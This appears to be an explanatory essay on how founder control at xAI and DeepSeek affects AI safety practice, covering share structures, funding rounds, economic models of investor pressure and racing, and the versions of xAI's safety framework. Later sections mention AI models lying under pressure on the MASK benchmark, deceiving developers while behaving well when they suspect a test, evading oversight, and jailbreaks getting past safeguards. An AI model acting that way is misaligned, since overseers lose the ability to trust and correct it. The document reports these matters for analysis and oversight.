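# Safety practices at AI labs shielded from their investors: xAI, DeepSeek and their peers

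## Who pays for xAI and DeepSeek, and who can overrule their founders

Frontier labs train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. This costs billions of dollars, and most labs get the money from outside investors who expect some say in return. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023, and the Chinese hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek the same year. At these two labs, however, the founder makes the decisions, and the people who invested alongside him have little power to stop him or change his course.

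That matters for safety because a lab does much of the safety work on its own models, by its own rules. Governments and outside researchers expect it to test a new model before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They also expect it to check whether the model deceives people or resists correction, which could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The lab should publish a safety framework that sets out which risks it tests for, what results would stop a release, and who decides. A framework usually contains thresholds, which are test results beyond which the lab must hold the model back or add safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving dangerous help). With each model the lab should also publish a model card, a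 report on the tests and safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI, promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. None of this work earns money directly, and a failed test can delay a launch, so it matters who can insist on the work and who can waive it.

### How investors press a company

Investors have four channels: votes, the right to sell, access to information, and the company's need for their next cheque.

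Voting is the most direct way for investors to overrule a founder. Shareholders elect the board, which hires and fires the chief executive. Each shareholder's voting power depends on the share classes, because a founder whose shares carry ten votes each can own less than half of a company and still outvote all the other shareholders.

Shareholders can also put pressure on management without voting, by selling their shares. When holders who dislike what management is doing sell, the share price falls, which makes new capital more expensive for the company and the stock it offers staff less valuable. A lock-up, a contract term that forbids selling for a set time, prevents this while it lasts. Both voting and selling depend on information, since shareholders cannot object to a skipped safety test they don't know about. Investors in private companies get information through board seats and contracts,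 while investors in listed companies get it from the accounts and risk disclosures that securities law requires.

The need for new funding probably matters most at young AI labs, which spend far more than they earn and have to go back to investors every year or so. Whoever provides the money can attach conditions to it, regardless of who owns the shares.

A shielded lab is one whose outside investors cannot outvote the founder, remove the founder or cut off the founder's funding. An investor-backed lab depends on outside investors who have some real means of influence. The difference is a matter of degree, and investors can have one means of influence over a lab but lack another. They may use their influence to push for more caution or for an earlier launch.

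### xAI: outside money, no outside control

xAI was never free of outside money, only of outside control. The company announced that it had raised $6 billion in May 2024, another $6 billion that December and $20 billion in January 2026. Its backers over those rounds included the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, the asset manager Fidelity and Gulf state funds.

Musk meanwhile moved the lab between his own companies. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus filed on June 3, xAI acquired X, the former Twitter, on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. SpaceX restated its past accounts as if the three businesses had always been one, on the ground that both deals were between entities "under common control", meaning that Musk already controlled the buyer and the seller each time. This is the best documentary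 evidence that xAI's outside investors, despite their billions, did not control it while it was private. It is less clear what they could see of its internal affairs.

The lab's new owner, SpaceX, renamed it SpaceXAI and then, in October 2026, SpaceXSI, where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". The Russian technology site iXBT reported the second change in *Теперь не SpaceXAI, а SpaceX Super Intelligence. Разработчиков Grok переименовали* (2026) and linked it to a Trump administration push to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

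SpaceX went public in June 2026, and xAI with it. It sold its shares at $135 each, with trading due to begin on June 12 (*Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). When the sale closed on June 15, SpaceX reported that it had raised about $85.7 billion and that the underwriters had bought all the extra shares their option allowed.

Public shareholders received Class A stock, which has one vote a share, while Musk holds mostly Class B, which has ten. SpaceX calculated that he would have 82.3% of the votes after the listing if the underwriters used their full option, which they did. Its other figure, 84.4%, also counts shares he has options to buy. By the share counts in the prospectus, the 82.3% comes from about 46% of the stock. About 1.3 billion of his Class B shares have not vested because he has not yet met performance and other conditions,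 but he can already vote them, and by the same counts they carry about a fifth of all votes.

According to the prospectus, Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors as long as any Class B share exists, and only they can remove Musk from the board or from his posts as chief executive and chairman. He owns more than 90% of that class. In a letter that Fortune (2026) reported in May, a group of fund overseers observed that "as a mathematical matter" he can lose his job only by voting against himself. SpaceX counts as a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules, so it does not need a majority of independent directors. It told buyers that it would use some of the exemptions that come with this status.

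Ordinary shareholders can hardly bring a proposal to a vote, let alone win. SpaceX's bylaws require anyone who puts a proposal to a shareholder meeting to hold 3% of the voting shares for six months, a stake the company valued at about $53 billion, and to solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18% of the votes, so a proposal on safety testing at xAI, for example, could not reach the ballot unless its sponsor first solicited Musk's vote. The 3% threshold also applies to shareholder suits brought on the company's behalf against its directors.

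One outside investor, Valor Equity Partners, clears that bar. Its funds hold about 503 million shares, just under 4% of the company. But Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board, and Valor leases computing equipment to xAI under three contracts worth about $20.2 billion over their full terms. The outsider best placed to press Musk therefore has a large financial interest in xAI's continued expansion.

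Selling is easier, since people who bought in the offering can sell on any trading day. Earlier investors face a 180-day lock-up with several early releases, according to *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to Musk from the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of American pension funds and other asset owners. They may sell up to 20% of their shares after the second-quarter results and a further 7% on each of five dates from the seventieth day on. Musk himself must wait 366 days. Selling can put some pressure on him, because a falling share price would reduce his wealth and make it harder to pay staff in stock. But it takes no votes from him. A Class B share generally turns into a one-vote Class A share when its holder sells, so each sale by another Class B holder raises Musk's share of the total vote.

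The Council objected to nearly all of this in a letter sent on June 9. It wanted one vote per share or, failing that, an end to the extra votes within seven years. The prospectus sets no end date for them. SpaceX priced the offering two days later and sold every share, which suggests that buyers either did not mind the terms or did not object strongly enough to pass up the shares.

The listing has changed disclosure more than anything else. As a private company, xAI did not have to publish accounts. SpaceX now has to report quarterly, and its prospectus already includes figures that outsiders could previously only guess at, such as the AI business's losses and the terms of the Valor leases. In the prospectus, SpaceX also admits that it had not yet tested its internal financial controls to the standard for listed companies and could not rule out a serious weakness in them. Securities law requires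 disclosure of financial results and material risks but not of dangerous-capability test results, so shareholders will see those only if xAI chooses to publish them or AI law requires it to.

Musk is most vulnerable in his need for new funding. SpaceX's AI segment, which includes xAI and X, reported an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Capital spending on AI was $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in that quarter. Starlink, the satellite internet business, made an operating profit of only about $1.2 billion in the same quarter. Payments from a rival cover some of the gap. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a contract to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

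However, the listing raised $85.7 billion. If the whole company kept making capital investments at its first-quarter rate of $10.1 billion a quarter, that money would last about two years, not counting operating losses or money from Starlink and Anthropic. Musk can therefore go a long time without asking anyone for funds, though he may well have to ask again after that.

### DeepSeek: from one man's hedge fund to a round on his terms

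Until this summer, DeepSeek was closer to the popular picture of a self-funded lab. High-Flyer, the quantitative hedge fund that Liang also founded, paid for it entirely with its own money (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). High-Flyer trades with clients' money, but those clients hold stakes in its funds and have no claim on DeepSeek. DeepSeek had no outside investors, so none of the four channels existed. The lab was still constrained, however, by its dependence on the hedge fund's fortunes.

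Liang explained the arrangement in two interviews with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. In May 2023 he said that he had talked to possible backers and found many venture capitalists wary of funding research, because they need an exit (a sale or listing that returns their money) and so want products on the market soon. He concluded that a lab that put research first would have trouble raising money from them. His reasoning was more that the two sides wanted different things than that he objected to investors on principle. In July 2024 he said that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money in the short term, and that its problem had never been money but the American ban on exports of advanced chips.

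He changed course in 2026, and DeepSeek closed its first outside round in June. In April, The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* had reported talk of raising at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion. The final round raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, put the resulting valuation at about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion), citing one unnamed source. Liang was the largest investor, contributing around 20 billion yuan of his own money.

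Most investors put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, rather than buying shares in DeepSeek directly. They have no voting rights and cannot sell for five years. The exception is a state-backed Chinese AI investment fund, which invested directly and keeps its votes. The Decoder relayed these terms from The Information, an American technology publication, and no public filing comparable to SpaceX's prospectus confirms them. Reports of the round's size and of Liang's own contribution are more reliable because several outlets agree on them. The sums for the largest outside backers are less certain. When Dina wrote, the internet company Tencent was "weighing" about 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL around 5 billion.

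If the reported structure is right, the money from Tencent and CATL may have added to Liang's voting weight, because a partnership's manager ordinarily casts the votes on the shares it holds. Ordinary shares would have given the two companies few votes anyway. At a valuation of 400 billion yuan, 50 billion buys an eighth of the company, and the roughly 30 billion that did not come from Liang buys about 7.5%. The state fund's stake must be smaller still, and no report mentions a veto or a board seat. Its votes matter mainly as a sign that Beijing would not accept the terms that Tencent accepted. The Chinese state can press DeepSeek as its regulator whether or not it holds shares.

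The five-year lock-up prevents investors from selling until about the middle of 2031. Almost nothing is known about what information they receive, because DeepSeek is private, publishes no accounts like SpaceX's, and the contract that sets what investors can see is not public. Liang told them at an online meeting in May, according to Jiang's unnamed source, that DeepSeek wanted to do whatever would make its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else. The Decoder adds that he put research ahead of short-term profit and planned to keep releasing models openly. Investors who joined after hearing this would have little basis for complaining later that he was neglecting revenue.

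Investors could still gain influence over Liang if he needs more money. DeepSeek's whole round is slightly smaller than what SpaceX spent on AI equipment and data centres in the first three months of 2026, so he will soon need more if he means to match the largest American labs in computing power. But DeepSeek has managed with far less than those labs have, and Liang supplied about two-fifths of this round himself, so for now investors seem to need a stake in DeepSeek more than he needs any one of them.

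| Channel | xAI, within SpaceX | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Musk has 82.3%; only Class B holders, nearly all of it his, can remove him | Investors in Liang's partnership have none; a state fund votes a small direct stake (press reports) |
| Right to sell | Open to buyers in the listing; earlier investors' lock-up ends in stages over 180 days; sales do not weaken Musk's votes | Closed for five years (press reports) |
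| Information | Quarterly accounts and risk disclosures since June 2026; no duty under securities law to publish safety tests | No public accounts; investors' private rights unknown |
| Next cheque | Heavy spending, but about $85.7 billion raised in June 2026, plus Starlink's profits and Anthropic's payments | High-Flyer alone until 2026; then over 50 billion yuan, about 20 billion of it from Liang |

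## Why freedom from investors might help or harm safety

Musk and Liang can each delay a model for more testing, or skip the testing, without asking their investors. Economists have argued since the 1980s over whether managers in general make better long-run decisions when capital markets watch them closely or leave them alone. They had oil companies and electronics makers in mind, but their arguments carry over to AI labs fairly well. Like the spending they disagreed about, safety testing costs money now, its benefits come late, and outsiders have trouble seeing what it achieves.

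### Spending that investors cannot see

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) makes the formal argument for shielding companies from investors. In its model, investors use a company's current earnings to forecast its future ones. Managers can raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's without investors seeing it. They do this by cutting something that would have paid off later, such as looking after existing customers.

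Investors in this model expect managers to pad earnings, so they subtract the padding when they value the shares. If one manager stopped, investors would still subtract the usual amount and conclude that the company was doing worse than it was. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would be better off with no padding and no discount, but no single manager can bring that about.

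The model has an exact solution:

c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα₀ / r]

Here c′(b) is what the company gives up next year for the last dollar it borrows this year, and r is the discount rate. π, between 0 and 1, measures how much managers care about today's share price, and α₀ is the weight investors put on current earnings when they forecast. If π is zero, managers stop borrowing at the right point, when the last dollar costs 1 + r next year. With invented values of 10% for r, 0.2 for π and 0.5 for α₀, managers give up $2.75 next year to show one more dollar today, though giving up more than $1.10 is wasteful.

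Stein suggests that π can stand for either the risk of a takeover or a lack of financial slack, meaning cash that lets a company invest without selling new shares. Shielding lowers π on both readings. Nobody can take SpaceX away from Musk, and the $85.7 billion from its listing gives it a great deal of slack.

The model also predicts which spending managers will cut first. Outsiders can see a new factory in the accounts, so cutting it does little to make the company look better. Managers instead cut spending that the accounts mix in with ordinary running costs. At an AI lab, data centres correspond to the factory, while the salaries of safety staff and an extra month of testing are lumped into operating expenses. Stein did not write about safety, but his model implies that, of two otherwise similar labs, the one that depends more on its share price or its next funding round will do less testing,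 and will cut testing before it cuts computing power. Economists have looked for this kind of effect in other industries, where there are more accidents to count.

*Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* sets out the common objection that short-term shareholders have no reason to dislike long-term investment, because they gain as soon as the market recognises a good investment and need not wait for it to pay off. This holds only if the market can recognise the investment, which is hard with safety testing because even a complete success produces no visible event, only the absence of an accident.

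Stein himself raises a more serious difficulty. The pressure depends on α₀, which is low for a start-up whose future rests on products it has yet to develop, because current earnings are a poor guide to its value. Lowering α₀ from 0.5 to 0.05 in the example cuts the cost of the last borrowed dollar from $2.75 to about $1.51. Frontier labs that lose billions of dollars a year look more like this second case. The argument for shielding them therefore also has to assume that investors judge a lab by other quick signals, such as release dates, test scores and user numbers, and that managers neglect safety to improve those. That is plausible, but it isn't in the model.

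xAI is no longer a free-standing start-up, however. Stein warns that merging a research business with a mature one can increase the pressure on research, because investors read the mature business's earnings closely and managers may raid the research budget to improve them. His example is Analog Devices, a semiconductor company that financed small technology firms. Until 1985 the losses of those firms did not appear in its own earnings. After a change in accounting rules they did, and its new investments of this kind fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research kept growing. This is one company, and Stein calls the case only suggestive. SpaceX now reports xAI's losses in the same accounts as Starlink's profits, although it lists them separately, which should help. Musk's hold on the votes protects xAI from this pressure better than the merger does.

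### Musk's fear of AI, and his truth-seeking argument

Stein's shielded manager is free to pay for safety, but he must also want to. Musk seemed to want to. Silicon UK's *Elon Musk Launches AI Startup xAI* (2023) reports that in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on the most advanced AI systems. When he presented xAI that July, he described himself as a long-standing campaigner for AI safety and claimed that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could.

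Shielding should help safety most when a lab's founder fears an accident, because no shareholder can make the founder hurry. The founders of Safe Superintelligence, a lab started in 2024, gave protection from short-term commercial pressure as a reason for its design. If this reasoning is right, such founders will accept costly delays that investor-backed rivals refuse.

Musk himself weakened that prediction. In the same discussion, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), he said a pause did not seem realistic. He chose to enter the race with what he considered a safer kind of AI.

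Musk reasoned that an AI that wants above all to understand the universe would not want to destroy the most interesting thing in it. He first made the argument on Fox News in April 2023, when he compared humanity's position to that of chimpanzees, which humans could exterminate but don't (The Decoder, 2023). In July he argued that the other planets of the solar system are dull next to Earth, so "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). On this view, developers should make an AI as curious and truthful as possible and need not program a morality into it.

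For this to protect anyone, the AI must acquire the curiosity its makers intend, and keeping people alive and free must be the best way to satisfy it. Critics doubt both. Developers have no reliable method for giving an AI a chosen goal, whether curiosity or kindness. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI that valued truth above everything would be lethal, because happy, free people are an inefficient way to produce truths.

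The second objection seems to me the stronger.

Musk compares humanity with barren planets, but a superintelligence would compare it with whatever else it could make from the same matter and energy, including better instruments and better minds. The chimpanzee example is not very reassuring either, because people find chimpanzees fascinating but have still cleared much of their forest and kept some of them in laboratories.

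xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) opens with truth-seeking, which remains part of the company's stated mission. The measures it lists against loss of control are more conventional, such as oversight, testing and training against deception. The quality of the founder's theory of safety matters a great deal at a shielded lab, because he doesn't have to convince anyone with power over him.

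### What managers do with spare money

Stein was arguing against the economist Michael Jensen, who thought that pressure from capital markets disciplines managers. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), Jensen focused on free cash flow, the cash left over once a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. He argued that shareholders want that money back, while managers prefer to keep it and grow the company past its best size because growth brings them power and higher pay. A company that funds projects with its own cash also avoids the scrutiny that comes with raising money from outsiders.

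Jensen's main evidence came from the oil industry. Oil prices rose tenfold in the 1970s, and by 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. The industry needed to shrink, but its managers kept exploring, and by one set of estimates each dollar they spent finding and recovering oil returned only 60 to 90 cents. They also bought businesses they did not understand. Mobil bought a retailer and Exxon bought an office-equipment maker, and Jensen counts such purchases among the least successful of the decade.

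Jensen's theory implies that an AI lab with plenty of money and no one to answer to will spend it on whatever its founder likes to build, probably more data centres and larger models. He makes an exception for fast-growing companies with good projects and no spare cash, because they must keep raising money from investors, who can assess them each time. xAI was in roughly that position while it was private. SpaceX's listing has removed that need for now, so on Jensen's reasoning the check on xAI's founder is weaker than before.

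DeepSeek does not fit Jensen's argument well. High-Flyer used its own money to enter a field far from its hedge-fund business, much as Exxon did with office equipment, but the venture was reportedly valued at $59 billion.

A deeper problem with using Jensen's theory to argue that investors improve safety is that it measures waste by what shareholders lose. By that measure, testing that protects the public but earns the company nothing is also waste, so investors who stop a founder's vanity projects may stop the testing too. Stein made a related point about leveraged buyouts, in which buyers load a company with debt. After these buyouts, companies cut both running costs and investment. Jensen's supporters can call this the removal of waste, but some good projects may have been cut as well, and the accounts would show higher profit margins in either case.

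### Control without a matching stake

Corporate lawyers have a narrower complaint, about founders who control a company while owning little of it. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) argues that these founders escape the two usual checks on people who run companies. A chief executive can lose the job for doing badly if the company has scattered shareholders. A majority owner can't be removed, but bears most of the cost of any mistake. A founder with most of the votes and less than 15% of the shares faces neither check, and can enjoy all the private benefits of control, such as running a larger company or steering business to another of their companies, while other people pay for most of the damage.

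The complaint fits Musk less well than one might expect, because with about 46% of SpaceX's stock he would bear nearly half of any loss in its value. But he could keep control with a much smaller stake. With ten votes a share, a founder who owns all the high-vote stock keeps a majority of the votes with just over 9% of the equity. The Class B holders' right to elect most of SpaceX's directors would last even below that level. Bebchuk and Kastiel call provisions of this type "hardwiring", because they preserve control however small the controller's stake becomes. In their data, more than 80% of the companies with two share classes had rules that would let the controller keep control with less than 10% of the equity.

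The investors who joined Liang in DeepSeek's June round together hold only about 7.5% of the company. Unless other insiders own a large share, Liang bears most of any losses himself.

Legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani, whom Bebchuk and Kastiel cite as opponents, argue that locking in a talented founder's control can raise a company's value because the founder can then carry out a strategy that investors would not have allowed. Bebchuk and Kastiel reply that this advantage fades in the years after a company goes public, while the costs grow. If they are right, founder control should do the most harm late in a company's life, and SpaceX has set no date for founder control to end.

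Founders may not need most of the votes to have great influence over a company. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025), a 2025 Delaware law counts shareholders as controllers only if they hold at least a third of the votes or have a contractual right to appoint most of the board. Another provision lets boards give major powers to a shareholder by contract. A founder could therefore have this influence without facing the scrutiny that courts reserve for controllers. Musk's 82.3% is far above the threshold, so the change matters more for founders with fewer votes.

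These arguments all concern a founder's motives, but a founder who cares about safety can still be wrong about how to achieve it, and owning a large stake doesn't correct a false belief. Investors may understand AI less well than he does, but a founder who has to persuade them must at least explain his reasoning to people who can refuse. If Musk is mistaken about curious machines, no shareholder can stop him from acting on the mistake. If this argument is right, shielded labs should behave more extremely in general, with some more careful than any investor would require and others much less so.

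### Racing, whoever pays

On a third view, competition matters much more than the source of the money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

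A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. In return it accepts an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance when

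s = µ / (en)

or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With µ = 1, two teams and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls by half, the risk drops to zero with two teams and to 60% with five. Knowledge of each other's capabilities makes things worse: with two teams and full enmity the risk rises from 50% to two-thirds, because a leader whose rival is close behind has reason to take chances.

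The model does not include who funds the teams, so it implies that a shielded lab and an investor-backed one in the same race will cut back on safety by about the same amount. Musk's remark that a pause was unrealistic fits this view, since he feared the technology and joined the race anyway.

Funding could still affect the risk through enmity (e). A founder who thinks his rivals are dangerous, or simply dislikes them, has a high e, and no one at a shielded lab can lower it. An investor with stakes in several labs cares less about which one wins, so investors of this kind would reduce the risk even if they never thought about safety. The model has only one winner and one round of decisions, so its percentages are illustrations. Its assumption that each team feels a disaster as a total loss is also optimistic, because a company can cause far more harm than it pays for.

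### A worked example

A hypothetical case shows how much that difference matters. A lab can delay a finished model for more testing. The delay would cost $0.4 billion in lost business and cut the chance of a serious accident from 6% to 2%. An accident would cost the company $5 billion and the public another $50 billion.

If a delay for testing costs $0.4 billion and cuts the risk of a $5 billion loss to the company by four percentage points, it is worth 0.04 × 5 = $0.2 billion to investors who care only about the company. They would refuse it. With the public's losses counted in full, the total loss is $55 billion, so the testing is worth 0.04 × 55 = $2.2 billion, more than five times its cost.

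Now suppose a founder who owns the whole company decides, and he counts each dollar of harm to the public as w dollars of his own. The delay is worth 0.2 + 2w to him, so he accepts it if w is at least 0.1, meaning he only has to count a dollar of public harm as 10 cents of his own.

But his decision also depends on how much he thinks the testing reduces risk. If he thinks it removes only one point of risk, the benefit shrinks to 0.05 + 0.5w, and he would delay only if w were at least 0.7. The delay would still be worth it for society, at $0.55 billion against $0.4 billion, but only a rather selfless founder would agree to it. A founder who was sure that his model was safe by design would expect no benefit from testing, so he would not delay however much he cared about the public.

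| Case (invented figures) | Cost of delay | Risk removed | Company's loss in an accident | Weight on public harm needed to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $0.4bn | 4 points | $5bn | 0.1 |
| Founder doubts the testing | $0.4bn | 1 point | $5bn | 0.7 |
| A rival would take customers during the delay | $1.2bn | 4 points | $5bn | 0.5 |
| Courts make the company pay for more of the harm | $0.4bn | 4 points | $15bn | 0 |

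In the last row, investors and founder switch roles. When an accident would cost the company more than $10 billion, well-informed investors want the delay for their own financial benefit, and a founder who refuses it is the reckless one. A manager under pressure may still refuse to delay because, as in Stein's model, the next results would show the delay's $0.4 billion cost but not the fall in risk from 6% to 2%.

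The size of the founder's stake also matters, because a founder with a small stake bears little of the cost of either recklessness or caution. In the last row, the delay leaves the company $0.2 billion better off, but a founder who owns a tenth of it gains only $20 million from waiting and might give that up for the satisfaction of launching first. This is Bebchuk and Kastiel's worry. In the starting case, the delay costs the company a net $0.2 billion, of which the same founder bears only $20 million.

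Investors push a lab to base its decisions on what the company stands to gain or lose. A founder shielded from them decides by his own standards instead, so his values and beliefs matter more, including how much he cares about strangers, how he feels about his rivals and whether he thinks testing works. Theory alone cannot settle whether this makes the lab safer, because that depends on the founder and on how much of the harm the company would have to pay for.

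## xAI's written safety rules, from the 2025 draft to June 2026

Since no one can overrule Musk on safety, xAI's published rules are the closest thing outsiders have to a commitment they can hold him to. xAI has published five versions of its safety framework: two drafts in February 2025, then texts dated August 2025, December 2025 and June 2026. The latest covers more risks and sets out a fuller procedure than any earlier version, but it omits the only two numerical limits that could have stopped a release.

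### The drafts of February 2025

The companies that promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish them. xAI (2025) published a draft on February 10, as that summit opened. It covered malicious use and loss of control. For malicious use, it focused on events that could kill more than a hundred people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

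xAI planned to set limits on how a model could score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. It had not chosen the limits yet, so it wrote "X%" in most places and put an example beside it. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses practical laboratory problems, the example limit was 15%. Expert virologists average 22.1% on questions in their own fields, and by January 2025 the best language models had reached 35.4%. xAI meant the limits as a check on whether its safeguards were good enough, so a model that knew the answers could presumably still pass by refusing to give them.

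The draft had two kinds of test for loss of control. One measured how often a model lies under pressure. The other measured a model's preferences, such as whether it favours outcomes that give it power or spread AIs like itself, and whether it resists changes to its values. xAI admitted that its plans here were not fully developed.

The draft's one strict rule was that safeguards are adequate only if a model's scores stay within the stated thresholds. A few lines later, xAI weakened this rule by adding that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risk shown by one benchmark. Its example was a model that could help attackers break into computers but would help defenders more.

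Ten days later xAI (2025) replaced the draft with a nearly identical one that added an exception. Under the first draft, Grok would answer dangerous requests only from vetted users such as safety auditors. Under the second, it would also answer anyone who asked for information easily found through an internet search. Refusing to repeat an encyclopaedia protects few people, but much of what a chatbot adds to a search engine is gathering scattered facts and explaining how they fit together. xAI's later versions list this "knowledge compilation" among the dangers.

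Both drafts applied only to future models "not currently in development", and xAI promised in both to publish an updated version within three months. Counting from the second draft, the deadline was May 20. xAI published the next version on August 20, three months late.

### Grok 4 without a model card

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, during that delay. Fortune (2025) reported that it came without a model card, and that xAI claimed to have tested the model internally but gave no details. Critics had already faulted other leading labs for publishing their cards late, but xAI appeared to have skipped the card altogether.

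Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly called the omission reckless, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI publicly called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Both work for competitors that gain if xAI looks careless, but anyone could check that there was no card.

xAI had not broken its own rules, because none applied. In a disclosure about training data attached to its December framework, xAI (2025) dated the start of Grok 4's training to about September 2024. The model was therefore already in development when xAI wrote the drafts, which excluded it. For its most capable model of that summer, xAI had no framework in force.

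A card for Grok 4 followed in August. xAI later removed the card's mention of the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body. Readers could no longer learn from the card that the institute, a more credible tester than the lab itself, had any part in the work. xAI now states on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes detailed cards for each of its frontier models.

### The two limits of August 2025

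On August 20 xAI (2025) published the first version of its safety policy that applied to its then-current models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists it as one of twelve such policies. Under its two "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and could lie in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on the MASK benchmark.

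xAI built the set of biology and chemistry questions with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. The restricted questions presumably correspond to what xAI called critical steps towards a weapon, such as planning an attack, getting round controls on supplies, and certain laboratory methods. AI filters watch conversations for these topics and replace the answer with a brief refusal.

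Someone building a weapon needs many correct answers, and a model at the 1 in 20 limit would leave most of the gaps open. But the user can ask again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a user who rephrased a question twenty times would have a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of getting an answer. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one wording will tend to refuse similar ones. A jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model ignore its safeguards, would work better, and xAI did not state whether its test included any. The questions are also internal to xAI, so outsiders depend on the company to report the score.

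MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, tests honesty rather than accuracy. In an invented example, testers ask a model directly whether an astronaut on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye, and the model answers no. They then tell it to act as a press officer for a tour company that promises in its brochures that the wall is visible from the Moon, and a customer asks if that is true.

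If the model now answers yes, it contradicts what it said when it wasn't under pressure, and MASK counts the answer as a lie. Admitting that the brochure is wrong counts as honest, and a vague reply counts as neither. A model that had believed the myth all along could repeat it to the customer without lying in this sense. The dishonesty rate is the share of such questions on which the model lies.

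xAI's limit would allow it to sell a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100. The February drafts had left the limit blank, with 50% as an example. xAI adopted that example and dropped the rest of the table, including the virology limit and the tests of whether a model seeks power. It wrote that it planned to add more thresholds later, and repeated this in December.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked the safety practices of AI companies, called the August framework dreadful. One of his main objections was that a MASK score is poor evidence about loss of control, because a model that plays a dishonest press officer is doing what its user asked. The greater danger is a model that deceives its developers for its own ends, and such a model could behave well whenever it suspected a test. xAI acknowledged in the framework that a system able to recognise a test may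 change its behaviour.

The limit also did not stop xAI from releasing Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, about a week after the framework came out. According to its model card, the model's dishonesty rate on MASK was 71.9%, well above the limit of 50%.

The limit had no exemption for programming models, though the score may matter less for this model than for a general chatbot, because a programming assistant seldom has to speak for a company with something to hide. The framework still allowed xAI to decide that the benefits of "a particular modality and/or type of release" outweighed the risks that a benchmark had identified, so xAI could set aside either limit whenever it chose. The framework did not name anyone who had to agree to an exception, or require xAI to publish its reasons.

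xAI loosened other promises between February and August as well. In the drafts it "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat of serious harm. By August it "may" do so if it judged this warranted. The same change from "would" to "may" affected the promise to shut down a system that was making a catastrophe more likely, and the promise to investigate afterwards. The strict rule that safeguards are adequate only within the thresholds disappeared. In its place xAI wrote that the need for some safeguards "may depend" on benchmark results.

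### December 2025 and the California law

The next version is dated December 30, two days before California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect. In it, xAI declared that the framework complied with the act, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must describe how they set and assess thresholds, use outside testers, respond to serious incidents, protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, and manage the risks of using their models inside the company.

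Most of what xAI added in December matches this list. The additions include audits to enforce the framework, monitoring for critical incidents, encryption of model weights, and a review of risks such as a model evading oversight before xAI uses it widely in-house. xAI also replaced its definition of catastrophe with California's, which requires a single incident to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The state's definition covers cases in which a model commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. xAI's earlier definition covered only weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism.

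xAI kept the limits of 1 in 20 and 1 in 2, along with the clause that allowed exceptions to them, but their legal force had changed. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own published framework. In August 2025 xAI had exceeded its MASK limit without legal consequence. From January 2026, a similar breach could have led to a case in which xAI would have had to rely on the exception clause.

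That gives every developer a reason to promise less, because a numerical commitment is easier to break, and easier to prove broken, than a promise to use good judgement. It isn't known whether this affected what xAI did next.

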